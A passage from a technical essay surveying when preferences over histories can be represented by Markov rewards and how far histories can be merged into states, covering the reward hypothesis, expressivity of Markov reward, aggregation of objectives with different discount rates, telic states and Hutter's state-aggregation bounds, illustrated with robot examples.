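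The commenter divides all possible trajectories (complete courses of events) into classes. Two trajectories belong to the same class if and only if no optimization process in our part of the universe is likely to distinguish between them.

Suppose a robot twitches according to a random sequence R. Probably no optimizer has a preference between R and some other random sequence R′, so trajectories in which the robot follows R are in the same classes as trajectories in which it follows R′. A utility function on these classes can't give R a higher score than R′. This rules out Shah's indicator utility and any other utility function that singles out twitching exactly according to R as best.

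The robot's policy can still tie for best, since a utility function that scores all classes equally makes every policy optimal. To show that some behaviour is incoherent, we would also have to exclude agents that are indifferent to almost everything, and the proposal includes no threshold for too much indifference.

The robot that always moves may be easier to represent as having a utility function than the one that twitches. A security company would care whether a robot patrolled two rooms or sat in one, so those trajectories belong to different classes, and a utility function could favour constant movement. If nobody had any use for a patrol, the trajectories would no longer belong to different classes. This criterion depends on whether anything is likely to have a given preference, which is at least partly an empirical question, whereas Broome's depends on whether the preference could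 be rational.

The word "likely" is important because, without it, a single hobbyist who trained a robot to reproduce R would put R in a class of its own. But it also brings back the problem with the grains of sugar. Perhaps no optimizer is likely to distinguish between two slightly different trajectories, but a long enough chain of slight differences can connect two trajectories that many optimizers would distinguish.

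Another participant objected that coherence theorems add little to an argument that depends on empirical facts about likely goals. The commenter had claimed only that "sufficiently optimised agents appear coherent" has a reasonable, non-vacuous interpretation. That interpretation still allows goals that can't be defined by the state of the world at a single moment, such as writing a book that at least one person reads every year for a thousand years.

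## When do preferences over histories reduce to rewards on states?

An agent's preferences over histories reduce to preferences over classes of histories if and only if the agent is indifferent between any two histories in the same class. Suppose its preferences meet the four von Neumann–Morgenstern assumptions, so that it has a utility u over complete histories. Indifference within each class makes u φ-uniform, and we can then write

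u(h) = v(φ(h))

where v gives each class a number. Only the probabilities of the classes now matter to the agent, so it is indifferent between any two lotteries over histories that give every class the same probability.

This doesn't yet give us a reward on states. Suppose a robot starts in room A and runs for three time steps, and φ counts the time steps it spends in room B. The history A, A, A is in class 0, A, B, B is in class 2, and the other two histories are in class 1. If the robot is indifferent between the two histories in class 1, it has a utility v over the three classes, but v can take any values. For example, the robot's owner might want it to check on B once and think a second check is a waste of time, so v is 0, 1 and 0. No rewards for A and B add up to these values, because without discounting the second time step in B would have to change the total by as much as the first.

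We can write any utility over histories as a sum of rewards if each reward may depend on the whole past. As *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* points out, we can define the reward for a step as the utility of the history with that step minus its utility without it. When we add these rewards, everything cancels except the utility of the complete history. In the example, the robot's first time step in room B earns 1 and its second earns −1, so the reward depends on more than the current room. In general, an agent would have to remember its entire history to work out its reward.

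### Which continuation to delay

The reward hypothesis, proposed by the reinforcement learning researcher Richard Sutton, is that we can think of all goals and purposes as maximizing the expected sum of a reward. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* identifies the conditions preferences must meet for this to be true with a Markov reward, which depends only on the agent's latest step.

Let t be one step of a history, and let X and Y be lotteries over what happens after it. Write tX for t followed by X. We want a utility of the form

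u(tX) = r(t) + γ(t)·u(X)

so that each step has a score of its own and everything after it counts at a discount. If u has this form, putting t in front of both X and Y multiplies the difference between them by γ:

u(tX) − u(tY) = γ(t)·[u(X) − u(Y)]

The axiom has to express this without mentioning utilities, since all we start with is preferences. We can rearrange the equation as u(tX) + γu(Y) = u(tY) + γu(X). Dividing by 1 + γ then turns each side into the expected utility of a lottery. The axiom, called temporal γ-indifference, requires the agent to be indifferent between the two lotteries:

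| Probability | One lottery | The other lottery |
|---|---|---|
| 1/(1 + γ) | t, then X | t, then Y |
| γ/(1 + γ) | Y | X |

If u has the form we want, both lotteries have an expected utility of [r + γu(X) + γu(Y)]/(1 + γ), which stays the same when we exchange X and Y.

For example, suppose a time step in B has reward 1, a time step in A has reward 0, and γ is ½. Let t be a step in B, X another step in B, and Y a step in A. One lottery gives a ⅔ chance of "B, B", worth 1½, and a ⅓ chance of "A", worth 0. The other gives a ⅔ chance of "B, A", worth 1, and a ⅓ chance of "B", also worth 1. Both have an expected utility of 1.

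The axiom is easiest to interpret without discounting (γ = 1). The probabilities are then equal, and the axiom requires the agent not to care which of two continuations is delayed by t, even if it much prefers one of them.

The proof that the axiom is sufficient is also short. Give the empty history a utility of 0 and define r(t) as the utility of t alone. If Y is the empty history, temporal γ-indifference becomes u(tX) = r(t) + γ(t)u(X), which is what we wanted. Applying this repeatedly gives, for a history of three steps,

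u(t₁t₂t₃) = r(t₁) + γ(t₁)r(t₂) + γ(t₁)γ(t₂)r(t₃)

The theorem is that an agent's preferences satisfy the four von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms and temporal γ-indifference if and only if some Markov reward and some discount between 0 and 1 represent them in this way. The reward is unique up to multiplication by a positive constant.

The theorem lets the discount vary from step to step, so it allows some rankings that a fixed discount would rule out. The robot described earlier ranks A, B, B first, A, A, A second and A, B, A last. No scores for the two rooms fit this ranking if both rooms have the same discount factor. But the ranking does fit if A has a score of 1 and no discount, while B has a score of 1.4 and halves the weight of everything after it. The totals are then 3.1, 3 and 2.9. A, B, A comes last because the visit to B halves the value of the time in A afterwards. A discount of 0 is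 also possible, and means that nothing after that step matters, as when a game of chess ends.

### What the next step may depend on

The theorem applies to any countable set of steps, so we still have to decide what a step includes. If a step includes only the current room, the theorem gives a state reward, R(s). If it includes the room and the action, the theorem gives a state-action reward, R(s,a). For any other feature map φ, we can use the state that φ assigns at each time as the step.

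Suppose a night watchman likes to change rooms, and so prefers the sequence "A, B" to "A, A" and "B, A" to "B, B". If the reward depends only on the current room, the first preference requires room B to have a higher reward than room A and the second requires the reverse, so no reward fits both. If the reward can also depend on the action, a reward of 1 for moving fits both. Adding the previous room to the state would also work.

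The problem is easier to see with a simpler axiom, memorylessness, which requires that an agent prefer X to Y if and only if it prefers tX to tY. The watchman violates this axiom because it prefers "B" to "A" after being in A but not after being in B. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh proposed memorylessness in *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making* (2022), and *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* compares it with temporal γ-indifference.

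Memorylessness leads to almost the same rewards. If putting t in front never changes how the agent ranks lotteries, then u(tX) and u(X) represent the same preferences over X and can differ only in their zero point and unit. So u(tX) must equal r + γu(X) for some r and some positive γ. This argument puts no upper limit on γ, so a memoryless agent can give later rewards more weight than earlier ones, which violates temporal γ-indifference if γ has to be at most 1. Temporal γ-indifference implies memorylessness except when γ is 0, because the agent is then indifferent between tX and tY even if it prefers X to Y. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh also have a stronger axiom, additivity, which forces γ to be 1.

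We can also use memorylessness to work out what a state should record. Two histories can share a state, as far as preferences are concerned, if the agent ranks all continuations the same way after both. The robot that should check on B exactly once prefers B next if it has never been there, prefers to stay away if it has been there once, and is indifferent after that. Three classes of histories (no visits to B, one visit, and more than one) are therefore enough to capture its preferences, however long it runs. These classes don't record the robot's current room, which it still needs to know to predict what "move" will do.

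### Tasks that no reward expresses

Someone who sets an agent a task usually doesn't have preferences over every lottery of histories. Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, therefore start from three simpler descriptions of a task:

- a set of acceptable policies, all of which should be better than every other policy
- a ranking of policies, which may leave some pairs unranked
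- a ranking of trajectories of a fixed length, which again may be incomplete

The environment is a finite MDP without a reward, and policies are deterministic and depend only on the current state. The reward may depend on the state, the action and the next state, but not on anything earlier. The reward expresses a task if the policies' expected discounted rewards from the starting state, or the trajectories' total rewards, satisfy the task's requirements.

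For each kind of task, they found an example that no such reward expresses. Their main example has two states and two actions, and a policy is acceptable if it takes different actions in the two states. Suppose a tram carries a robot back and forth between rooms A and B, and the robot shows a red or a green lamp in each room. Someone outside wants the colour to show which room the robot is in, but doesn't mind which colour stands for which room.

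| Lamp in A | Lamp in B | Reward for a round trip | Acceptable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | Green | R(A, red) + γR(B, green) | Yes |
| Green | Red | R(A, green) + γR(B, red) | Yes |
| Red | Red | R(A, red) + γR(B, red) | No |
| Green | Green | R(A, green) + γR(B, green) | No |

Under any reward function, the rewards of the two acceptable policies add up to the same total as those of the two unacceptable ones, so the acceptable policies can't both be better than both of the others. If both acceptable policies are optimal, then every policy is optimal.

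The same example covers the other kinds of task, because a set of acceptable policies is a ranking with two levels, and the four sums in the table are also the total rewards of the four possible two-step trajectories. The person's preferences violate temporal γ-indifference, because whether red or green is better in B depends on the colour in A. We can fix this by adding the last colour to the state and rewarding the robot for changing it.

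Abel and colleagues mention a similar task on a grid, where the robot should always move in the same direction but may choose which. If all four directions are optimal from every square, then wandering at random is also optimal.

These tasks are a problem because several policies are acceptable. If only one is acceptable and the reward may depend on actions, we can reward the robot for doing what that policy does, as with the indicator utility. This can fail only if the policy includes instructions for states the robot never reaches. Suppose the acceptable policy is "stay in A, but move if in B", and the robot starts in A. It stays there forever, so no reward can make this policy better than "stay in both rooms". *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* treats this case differently from the lamps. The two policies produce the same histories, so someone who prefers one to the other isn't expressing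 a preference over histories.

Abel and colleagues also consider a weaker requirement, under which the acceptable policies must all be better than the rest but need not be equally good. Some more tasks can be expressed this way. Suppose the robot may do anything except show green in both rooms. No reward makes the three acceptable policies equal without making the fourth equal too. But if red earns 1 and green earns 0, all three are better than showing green twice. The colour-coding task can't be expressed even under the weaker requirement, by the argument from the table.

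Adding facts to the state doesn't help if the agent's preferences violate independence. For example, an agent might want the highest expected profit for which its expected safety score is not negative. A risky run has a profit of 1 and a safety score of −1, while a careful run has a profit of 0 and a safety score of 1. The agent prefers an even chance of the two to a certain risky run, which fails the safety requirement. But its preference reverses if each option has a ½ chance of being replaced by a careful run. The certain risky run then becomes an even chance of the two runs, with an expected profit of ½ and an expected safety score of 0, while the other option has an expected profit of only ¼. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* uses an example like this to show that constrained objectives can violate independence. No utility over histories fits these preferences unless the histories record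 the odds, and without such a utility, no reward on states can represent them.

### Finding a reward or ruling one out

For any finite environment and any of the three kinds of task, Abel and colleagues give an algorithm that either finds a reward that expresses the task or shows that there is none. The algorithm works because a policy's value depends linearly on the reward. To get the value, we multiply the reward for each action in each state by how often the policy takes that action there, discounting later occasions, and add up the results. "This policy is better than that one" is then a linear inequality in the unknown rewards, and linear programming can find the rewards that satisfy all the inequalities by the widest margin. If that margin is zero, no reward expresses the task.

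The algorithm compares the acceptable policies only with their neighbours, the unacceptable policies that differ from an acceptable one in a single state. Comparing the acceptable policies with every other policy would take too long, because the number of policies grows exponentially with the number of states. With four states and three actions, there are 81 deterministic policies, but each differs from only eight others in a single state.

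If every acceptable policy is better than all the neighbours, meaning the unacceptable policies that differ from an acceptable one in a single state, then it is better than every unacceptable policy. We can turn any unacceptable policy into an optimal one by a series of improvements, each of which changes its action in one state. The optimal policy must be acceptable, since otherwise improving an acceptable policy would lead through a worse neighbour. The series therefore passes through a neighbour before it reaches the acceptable set. That neighbour is at least as good as the starting policy and worse than every acceptable policy, so the starting policy is worse than every acceptable policy too.

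The algorithm runs in polynomial time when rewards can be any number. If only a few values are allowed, such as 0 and 1, the problem becomes NP-hard, so probably no efficient algorithm solves every case.

Abel and colleagues ran the algorithm on small random environments to see how often a reward exists that expresses a given set of acceptable policies. They drew 200 random sets for each setting. By default, an environment had four states, three actions and a discount factor of 0.95, and a set had two policies. They varied each of these, as well as the randomness of the environment and how much the acceptable policies differed. In nearly every setting, some of the sets had no such reward. The proportion with a reward fell when the policies differed more, as we would expect from the lamps.

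So inexpressible tasks also occur outside specially constructed examples. But we can't infer from the experiment how often they arise in practice, because people don't pick acceptable policies at random. The authors also warn that the trends may be specific to the environments they tested.

They then tested whether an agent could learn from a reward designed by the algorithm. The agent moved around a four-by-three grid containing a goal and a fire, and it slipped sideways 35% of the time. Two very cautious policies were acceptable. In 50 runs of 250 episodes each, the agent quickly learned one of them from the designed reward. With the usual reward of +1 for the goal and −1 for the fire, it settled on slightly different behaviour. The result is less impressive than it sounds, because the designers had to know which policies they wanted before they could compute the reward.

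A reward on states also commits an agent to more than a policy does. Suppose a robot's task is to press button 1 in room A and button 2 in room B. In one building, button 1 makes it stay and button 2 makes it move, so it ends up in A. In another building the buttons are swapped, so it ends up in B. To express the task, a reward on rooms must score A higher in the first building and B higher in the second, so no single reward on rooms works in both. Abel and colleagues use an environment of this kind to prove that a task can be expressible in each of two environments separately but not in both at once. A reward for pressing the right button would work in both buildings, but that is a state-action reward.

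### Combining objectives with different discount rates

Even if each of an agent's objectives has a Markov reward, their combination may not. *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards* (Pitis, 2023) gives the example of someone who chooses each day between work and play. Play gives a reward of 0.5 and has a discount factor of 0.5, because its pleasure is mostly immediate. Work gives a reward of 0.3 and has a discount factor of 0.9. The value of a plan is the sum of its values for the two objectives.

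| Plan | Total value |
|---|---|
| Always play | 1.00 |
| Always work | 3.00 |
| Play today, then always work | 3.20 |
| Play today and tomorrow, then always work | 3.18 |

The best plan is to play today and work from tomorrow on. But tomorrow the person faces the same choice with the same values, so playing one more day looks best again. A person who always follows the plan that looks best ends up with the worst plan in the table.

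These preferences aren't memoryless. A single day of play (0.5) is better than a single day of work (0.3). But after a day of play, another day of play adds 0.25 to the total and a day of work adds 0.27, so today the agent would rather play and then work tomorrow than play on both days.

Pitis proves that, under three assumptions, combining values in some way other than adding them does not avoid the problem. Each objective and the combination must meet the von Neumann–Morgenstern assumptions. They must also be dynamically consistent, meaning that the agent ranks tomorrow's options the same way today as it does tomorrow. And if two prospects are equally good according to every objective, they must be equally good according to the combination. An earlier theorem by the economist John Harsanyi then implies that the combination's value is a weighted sum of the objectives' values, plus a constant.

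Suppose there are two objectives with weights w₁ and w₂. Today, each objective multiplies the value of the future by its own discount factor, γ₁ or γ₂. The combination needs a single discount factor γ for the weighted sum. For the two calculations to agree whatever the future holds, we need

w₁γ₁ = w₁γ and w₂γ₂ = w₂γ

This means that γ₁ = γ₂ unless one objective has zero weight. Fixed weights therefore cannot consistently combine objectives with different discount factors.

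We can fix this by multiplying each objective's weight by its discount factor after each step. After one day, the weights are 0.5 for play and 0.9 for work. Play is then worth 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 and work is worth 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.27, so the person works, as planned. The reward now depends on the past, but only through the weights, so adding the weights to the state, one number per objective, makes the reward Markov again. Pitis leaves the combined objective's discount factor open, because the argument determines only the ratio between the weights.

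Under this solution, the person works forever because of what they wanted on the first day, even if they later come to want something else. Pitis considers this a serious objection to dynamic consistency over long periods and suggests letting old weights gradually fade. In one of his examples, a person slowly comes to value occasional play. If the old weights fade at 10% per step, the person plays once, works for 14 steps and then plays every tenth step. By the person's first-day preferences, this plan has a value of 3.105, compared with a maximum of 3.2.

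Pitis also objects to starting from preferences over complete histories, as *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* does. People often care about what might have happened, like the mother who tosses a coin to decide which child gets a treat, so it is unclear why their preferences over histories should satisfy independence. He starts instead from preferences over prospects, which are the random futures that follow from a state and a policy.

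### Starting from the goal

So far we have chosen the states first and then asked whether a reward on them fits. In *States as goal-directed concepts*, Amir, Niv and Langdon (2024) start with a goal and derive the states from it. They define a goal in the same way as *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, and put two probability distributions over histories in the same class if they are equally desirable under that goal. They call these classes telic states, from the Greek word for an end or purpose.

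*Goals and the Structure of Experience* (Amir, Tiomkin and Langdon, 2025) illustrates the idea with six routes from home to a park. If you only want to get to the park, all six belong to one telic state. If you also want coffee on the way, the partition becomes finer and separates the routes that pass your favourite café from those that don't.

Telic states meet the condition at the start of this section by definition, because the agent is indifferent within each class. So they can't be used to test whether an agent has a utility over states. Any agent that meets the von Neumann–Morgenstern assumptions has a utility over its own telic states, including one whose utility is the indicator utility for twitching. Broome's rule merges two histories if it would be irrational to prefer one to the other, whereas the telic-state definition merges them if the agent has no preference between them.

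Telic states may also omit information an agent needs to act well. Suppose the goal is to spend as many time steps in B as possible. The histories A, B, A and A, A, B are then equally good, so they belong to the same telic state, but the robot should move to B after the first and stay there after the second. It would therefore have to know its current room as well as its telic state. Amir and colleagues acknowledge that grouping past experience into telic states loses information and does not necessarily give a Markov process.

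They applied the idea to rats that chose between two wells of sugar water, which differed in how much they delivered and how soon. The researchers assumed that each rat's goal was a weighted sum of preferences for large over small amounts, short over long delays, and right over left choices, and estimated the weights from the rat's behaviour. The weights on amount and delay were significantly larger than those for simulated rats that chose at random. This is good evidence that the rats wanted more sugar sooner, but weaker evidence that rats divide their experience into telic states, because the researchers chose the form of the goal in advance and random choice is an easy alternative to beat.

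In practice, an agent can't distinguish between success rates that are almost equal. Amir and colleagues therefore treat two distributions as equivalent if their chances of success differ by at most a small amount ε. This brings back the problem of the grains of sugar, because a series of differences of at most ε can add up to a large difference.

The 2025 paper also proposes that an agent should choose goals partly for the states they produce. At the start of a chess game, checkmate is too far away to guide a player's next move, so it helps to aim at developing pieces and controlling the centre. The paper's algorithm limits how much an agent can change its policy in one step and looks for telic states that are out of reach. When it finds one, it adds an intermediate state and ranks it between the agent's current behaviour and the distant state. This new goal distinguishes between more histories,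 so the agent can reach it in smaller steps.

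## How far can histories be merged before the best policy is lost?

To act well, an agent may need to know things that its preferences don't depend on, such as which room it is in. In *Extreme State Aggregation Beyond MDPs*, Hutter takes the rewards as given and studies how many histories can share a state before an agent that knows only the state does worse than one that remembers its whole history.

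### Predicting the next state and reward

The classical condition for merging histories is bisimulation, which requires the merged process to be an MDP. Every history in a class must give the same probabilities for the next state and reward.

The current-room map meets this condition for a robot that gets a reward for being in B, but fails it if the door jams for one cycle each time the robot uses it. A robot that has just moved from B to A can't go straight back, but one that has been in A for a while can move to B at once. The map puts both histories in the same class even though "move" has different results after them.

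When bisimulation holds, merging preserves the best policy. Let q*(s, a) be the best expected discounted reward in the merged process after taking action a in state s. Hutter proves that q*(s, a) equals Q*(h, a) for every history h in state s, so the same actions are best. To see why, let δ be the largest difference between the two functions. Each is the expected next reward plus γ times the value of what follows. The next rewards have the same probabilities in both cases, and the values of what follows differ by at most δ. So δ is at most γδ, and because γ is less than 1, δ is 0.

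Bisimulation is often stricter than necessary, because it requires a state to predict the next state correctly even when a wrong prediction wouldn't change what the agent should do.

### Merging histories with similar prospects

Hutter's weaker condition is that Q* must be nearly φ-uniform. For any two histories h and h̃ in the same class, and for every action a,

|Q*(h, a) − Q*(h̃, a)| ≤ ε

where ε is some small number. The two histories can lead to quite different states, as long as each action is worth about the same after both.

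Without bisimulation, the chance of getting from one state to another may depend on the history, so the agent has no fixed probabilities to plan with. To construct fixed probabilities, Hutter takes each state and action and computes a weighted average of the probabilities of the next state and reward over all the histories merged into that state. The result is an MDP, even if the real merged process is not. We can solve this surrogate MDP by standard methods and have the agent take, after each history, the action that is best in the surrogate for its current state.

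Hutter's theorem is that after any history, this policy's value falls short of V* by at most

2ε/(1 − γ)²

For the proof, let δ again be the largest difference between q* in the surrogate and the true Q*. If the surrogate had the right values for all later states, q*(s, a) would be an average of Q*(h, a) over the class, which is within ε of Q*(h, a) for every history h in the class. Wrong values for later states add an error of at most γδ. So δ ≤ ε + γδ, and therefore δ ≤ ε/(1 − γ).

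In a single choice, the surrogate's value may be too high by up to ε/(1 − γ) for the action it ranks first, and too low by up to the same amount for the truly best action. An agent that chooses the wrong action once and acts optimally afterwards therefore loses at most 2ε/(1 − γ). But the agent can make a similar mistake in every cycle. With discounting, these losses add up to at most 1 + γ + γ² + … = 1/(1 − γ) times the maximum loss from one mistake, which gives the bound.

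If ε is 0, the agent loses nothing. For larger values, the bound depends heavily on the discount factor γ. When ε is 0.01 and γ is 0.5, the agent loses at most 0.08 out of a possible total of 2. With the same ε, it loses at most 2 out of 10 when γ is 0.9. When γ is 0.99, the bound is 200, which is useless because no policy can earn more than 100.

The average can use any weights, even different ones for different actions. All the histories in a class have almost the same Q*, so the choice of weights barely changes the average of Q*.

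### Four states that merge into two

Hutter gives an example in which the merged process is far from being an MDP, yet merging does no harm. His four original states are abstract, but we can think of each as a combination of a robot's room and its mode. In regular mode the robot always moves, and in random mode it moves half the time. The mode may change between cycles, and the robot controls neither its movement nor its mode. Here are the rewards and values for γ = ½.

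| Room and mode | Reward | Chance of being in B next | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, regular | 0 | 1 | 2/3 |
| A, random | 1/6 | ½ | 2/3 |
| B, regular | 1 | 0 | 4/3 |
| B, random | 5/6 | ½ | 4/3 |

Suppose we merge the states that share a room. A robot in room A is certain to be in B next if it is in regular mode, but has only an even chance in random mode, so the merge substantially violates bisimulation. The two states still have the same value. In random mode, the lower chance of reaching B reduces the expected value by ½ × ½ × (4/3 − 2/3) = 1/6, but the robot gets exactly that much extra reward for being in that mode.

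The surrogate MDP has the right values whatever weights we use. If we give all the weight to regular mode, a robot in A gets no reward and always reaches B. If we weight the modes equally, it gets a reward of 1/12 and reaches B three quarters of the time. Both versions give A a value of 2/3. Hutter chose the rewards so that these differences cancel, and any other γ would need different rewards. We shouldn't expect the differences to cancel exactly in practice, but his theorem requires only that the values be close.

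### A merger that reverses the best action

Hutter shows that merging histories can fail even when the same action is best after all of them. After such a merge, the agent could still follow the best policy by looking only at its state, because it needs to know which action is best but not exactly how bad the others are.

His example has two original states and two actions. For the robot, suppose the actions are to go to room A (or stay there if it is already in A) and to let a coin toss determine its next room. The discount factor is 0, so only the next reward matters.

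| Action | Reward in A | Reward in B | Average reward if the robot always does this |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go to A | 1/6 | 1 | 1/6 |
| Toss a coin | 0 | ½ | ¼ |

Going to A gives a higher reward in both rooms, so it is always best. When the two rooms are merged into a single state, Hutter calculates the surrogate's reward for each action by weighting the rooms by how much time the robot would spend in them if it always took that action. A robot that always goes to A is always in A, so the average reward for this action is 1/6. A robot that always tosses a coin spends half its time in each room, so the average for tossing is 1/4. Tossing the coin therefore has the higher reward in the surrogate, even though it is the worse action in both rooms. Statisticians call this kind of reversal Simpson's paradox.

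The reversal happens because B is a better room than A (V* is 1 in B and 1/6 in A), and tossing a coin is the only way to get back to B. Coin tossing earns more in the long run, but a robot with a discount factor of 0 counts only the immediate reward. According to Hutter, the same example works for any γ below 2/5, and other examples work for every γ.

The best policy survives if all histories in a class also have the same V*. The average value of their shared best action is then V*, whatever weights we use. No other action can have a higher average, because no action is worth more than V* after any of these histories. We can therefore merge histories with the same V* and the same best action, even if they differ in the values of the other actions.

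Hutter could prove this only for exact equality. He left open, as Open Problem 10, what happens if V* differs slightly within a class. He hoped to show that the agent's loss would also be small, but noted that rare histories might spoil the argument, and they do. *Reducing Planning Complexity of General Reinforcement Learning with Non-Markovian Abstractions* (Majeed and Hutter, 2021) reports that Jan Leike soon found a counterexample, which Hutter included in the 2016 journal version of his paper.

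Suppose, as a simpler case, that pressing button 1 and pressing button 2 are equally good after 999 of every 1,000 histories in some class, but that button 2 is worse by 1 after the remaining one. On average, button 2 is worse by 0.001. If γ is 0.9 and V* varies by up to 0.001 within each class, Majeed and Hutter's bound allows the surrogate's averages to be off by 0.018, so button 2 may have the higher average in the surrogate. The robot will then press button 2 after every history in the class, including those where it is worse. These histories may also stop being rare, because the weights in the average need not match how often each history occurs under the new policy.

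Majeed and Hutter solve the problem by merging less. Besides having the same best action and nearly the same V*, all histories in a class must have the same set of near-best actions. An action is near-best if its value is within ε(1 + 3γ)/(1 − γ) of the best action's. In the example, button 2 is near-best after most histories but not after the rare ones, so the rare ones go into a different class. An action that isn't near-best is clearly worse after every history in the class, so it remains clearly worse under any average over them. The agent then loses at most ε(1 + 3γ)/(1 − γ)².

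Majeed (2021) conjectured in his doctoral thesis, *Abstractions of General Reinforcement Learning*, that this kind of merging would work. He searched randomly generated environments for a counterexample and found none. The proof came later the same year.

### How many states are enough?

Hutter's theorem about Q* also limits the number of states that an agent needs. Rewards are at most 1, so Q* always lies between 0 and 1/(1 − γ). We can divide this range into intervals of width ε, which takes at most 1/(ε(1 − γ)) + 1 intervals. Now let the state record, for each action, which interval Q* falls into. Any two histories in the same state then have Q* within ε of each other for every action, as the theorem requires. If |A| is the number of actions, the number of states is at most

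(1/(ε(1 − γ)) + 1)^|A|

Let ε′ be the loss we are willing to accept. By the theorem, we can get this loss by choosing ε = ε′(1 − γ)²/2. Substituting this and rounding up gives Hutter's bound:

number of states ≤ (3/(ε′(1 − γ)³))^|A|

For γ = 0.9 and ε′ = 0.1 (1% of the highest possible total), the expression in brackets is 30,000, so an agent with two actions needs at most 30,000² = 9 × 10⁸ states.

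This number is very large, but it is the same for every environment, no matter how many different observations the agent can receive or how far back the environment's memory goes. Majeed and Hutter (2020), in *Exact Reduction of Huge Action Spaces in General Reinforcement Learning*, contrast this with states that must predict the next state. If such states come from camera images, a higher-resolution camera requires more of them, even if the extra detail doesn't help the agent get rewards. Many environments need far fewer states than the bound allows. A robot rewarded for being in room B has only two different sets of Q* values, one for each room, so two states are enough.

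Dividing Q* into fixed intervals also avoids the problem with the grains of sugar. A chain of tiny differences can't put two histories with very different Q* in the same state, because the chain eventually crosses from one interval into the next. Two histories with almost the same Q* may end up in different states, but the only harm is that there are more states.

The bound grows exponentially with the number of actions. With 16 actions, it is about 4 × 10⁷¹. Majeed and Hutter avoid this growth by splitting each action into a series of binary choices. To pick one of 16 actions, the agent makes four choices. The environment responds only after the fourth, and the agent gets no reward in between. Each choice has a discount factor of γ^¼, so four of them together discount the future by γ. The agent now always has two actions, so the exponent in the bound is 2. But it has to plan over four times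 as many steps, which makes the expression in brackets larger. The resulting bound grows with the sixth power of log₂|A| instead of exponentially with |A|.

The 2021 condition on near-best actions reduces the number of states further. Each state now records which interval V* falls into, which action is best, and which other actions are near-best. Only V* has to be divided into intervals, instead of a separate value for each action. There are |A| possible best actions and 2^(|A|−1) possible sets of other near-best actions, so the bound is still exponential in |A|, but with a much smaller base. Binary choices remove the exponential growth here too. The table compares the bounds for γ = 0.9 and a loss of at most 0.1.

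| What the histories in a state have in common | 2 actions | 16 actions |
|---|---|---|
| Similar Q* for every action | 9 × 10⁸ | 4 × 10⁷¹ |
| Similar Q*, with binary choices | 9 × 10⁸ | 2 × 10¹² |
| Similar V*, same best action and near-best actions | 1.5 × 10⁵ | 2 × 10¹⁰ |
| The same, with binary choices | 2.4 × 10⁵ | 1.2 × 10⁷ |

Majeed and Hutter warned in 2020 that even their improved bound was huge for any reasonable choice of γ and ε. The 2021 bounds are much lower, though a patient agent still needs many states. Majeed and Hutter suspect that the last of these bounds may be as low as possible for agents that plan with a surrogate MDP, but they haven't proved it.

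### Finding the map

Hutter himself raises the objection that these constructions require knowing Q* to assign a history to its state, and an agent that knew Q* could simply choose the best action without using states. He replies that a learning agent could start with a large collection of feature maps and search for a good one. The theorem makes this search easier because the agent only needs a map under which Q* is nearly φ-uniform, even if that map doesn't turn its environment into an MDP.

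Once the agent has such a map, it can learn the surrogate MDP by counting how often each action in each state led to each next state and reward. Hutter shows that these frequencies converge to the surrogate's probabilities under fairly weak conditions, even if the merged process is not an MDP. However, the agent must keep trying every action in every state.

Majeed proves a similar result for Q-learning, a popular method that doesn't estimate probabilities. A Q-learning agent keeps an estimate for each state and action. Whenever it takes action a in state s, gets reward r′ and arrives in state s′, it moves its estimate for s and a slightly towards r′ plus γ times its highest estimate for s′. Researchers had proved that the estimates converge to Q* in an MDP and in some environments obtained by merging the states of a finite MDP. Majeed extends this to any map for which Q* is exactly φ-uniform,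 provided that the agent can always get back to every state and its adjustments shrink at a suitable rate. The expected adjustment can depend on the history, because the same action in the same state may have different results after different histories. But it is always towards estimates that are closer to Q* by a factor of γ, so the estimates still converge.

Recognizing a bad map is harder, because the surrogate MDP always has a consistent solution, even if the map puts every history into a single state. The robot that merges its two rooms and decides to toss coins would find no error in its calculations. Hutter suggests comparing each map with a finer one. If the finer map gives different values of q* to states that the coarser map merges, the coarser map may have lost information that matters. With a map that distinguishes the rooms, the robot would find that B is worth more than A and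 that going to A is the better action in both.

### Merging histories under the indicator utility

Hutter's theorem applies to any reward between 0 and 1, including rewards that depend on the whole history. He doesn't apply it to the indicator utility, but we can. For any deterministic policy π, we use the corrected indicator utility as the reward. In each cycle, the agent gets 1 if it has followed π in every cycle up to and including the current one, and 0 otherwise. We assume that the process never ends.

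If the agent has followed π so far, the action that π prescribes is worth 1 + γ + γ² + … = 1/(1 − γ), and every other action is worth 0. If the agent has departed from π, all actions are worth 0. After any history, the Q* values are therefore either all 0, or 1/(1 − γ) for one action and 0 for the others, which gives at most |A| + 1 possible lists of values.

Let two histories share a state if and only if they have the same list. Q* is then exactly φ-uniform, so by Hutter's theorem with ε = 0, the best actions in the surrogate MDP are also best after every history. So |A| + 1 states are enough for any deterministic policy in any environment. An agent that follows the surrogate's best policy from the start does exactly what π prescribes and never reaches the state whose list is all zeros.

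For example, consider a robot that moves in prime-numbered cycles and stays in all others. With γ = ½, it needs three states.

| State | Q* for moving | Q* for staying |
|---|---|---|
| Has followed the policy, and the cycle number is prime | 2 | 0 |
| Has followed the policy, and the cycle number is not prime | 0 | 2 |
| Has departed from the policy | 0 | 0 |

The robot that always moves needs only the first and last kinds of state, because its policy never prescribes staying. With Shah's original utility, which ignores earlier mistakes, we can also drop the state for departures, which leaves this robot with just one state. The agent's past no longer affects the utility it can get, so Q* depends only on which action π prescribes next.

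(If the process can end early, following π is worth more when the run is likely to last longer, so Q* is no longer the same for all histories in a class. The |A| + 1 states still work for the corrected utility. In the surrogate, following π earns at least 1, and departing from it earns nothing.)

Even complex policies need only a small number of states, because all the complexity has moved into φ. To find the prime-number robot's state, we have to count its cycles, test whether the number is prime, and check every earlier action. For a robot that twitches according to a long random sequence, φ has to contain the whole sequence. A better measure of complexity would therefore have to include the description length of φ.

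A small number of states also doesn't show that an agent values those states. Hutter's theorems assume a reward and establish when the state is enough for choosing well by that reward. The reward doesn't have to be φ-uniform. In the four-state example, a robot in A gets 0 in regular mode and 1/6 in random mode, so its reward is not a function of its room, although its prospects are. Q* also excludes reward the agent has already earned, so two histories can share a state even if the agent earned far more in one than in the other.

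## What behaviour would show that an agent has no utility over given states?

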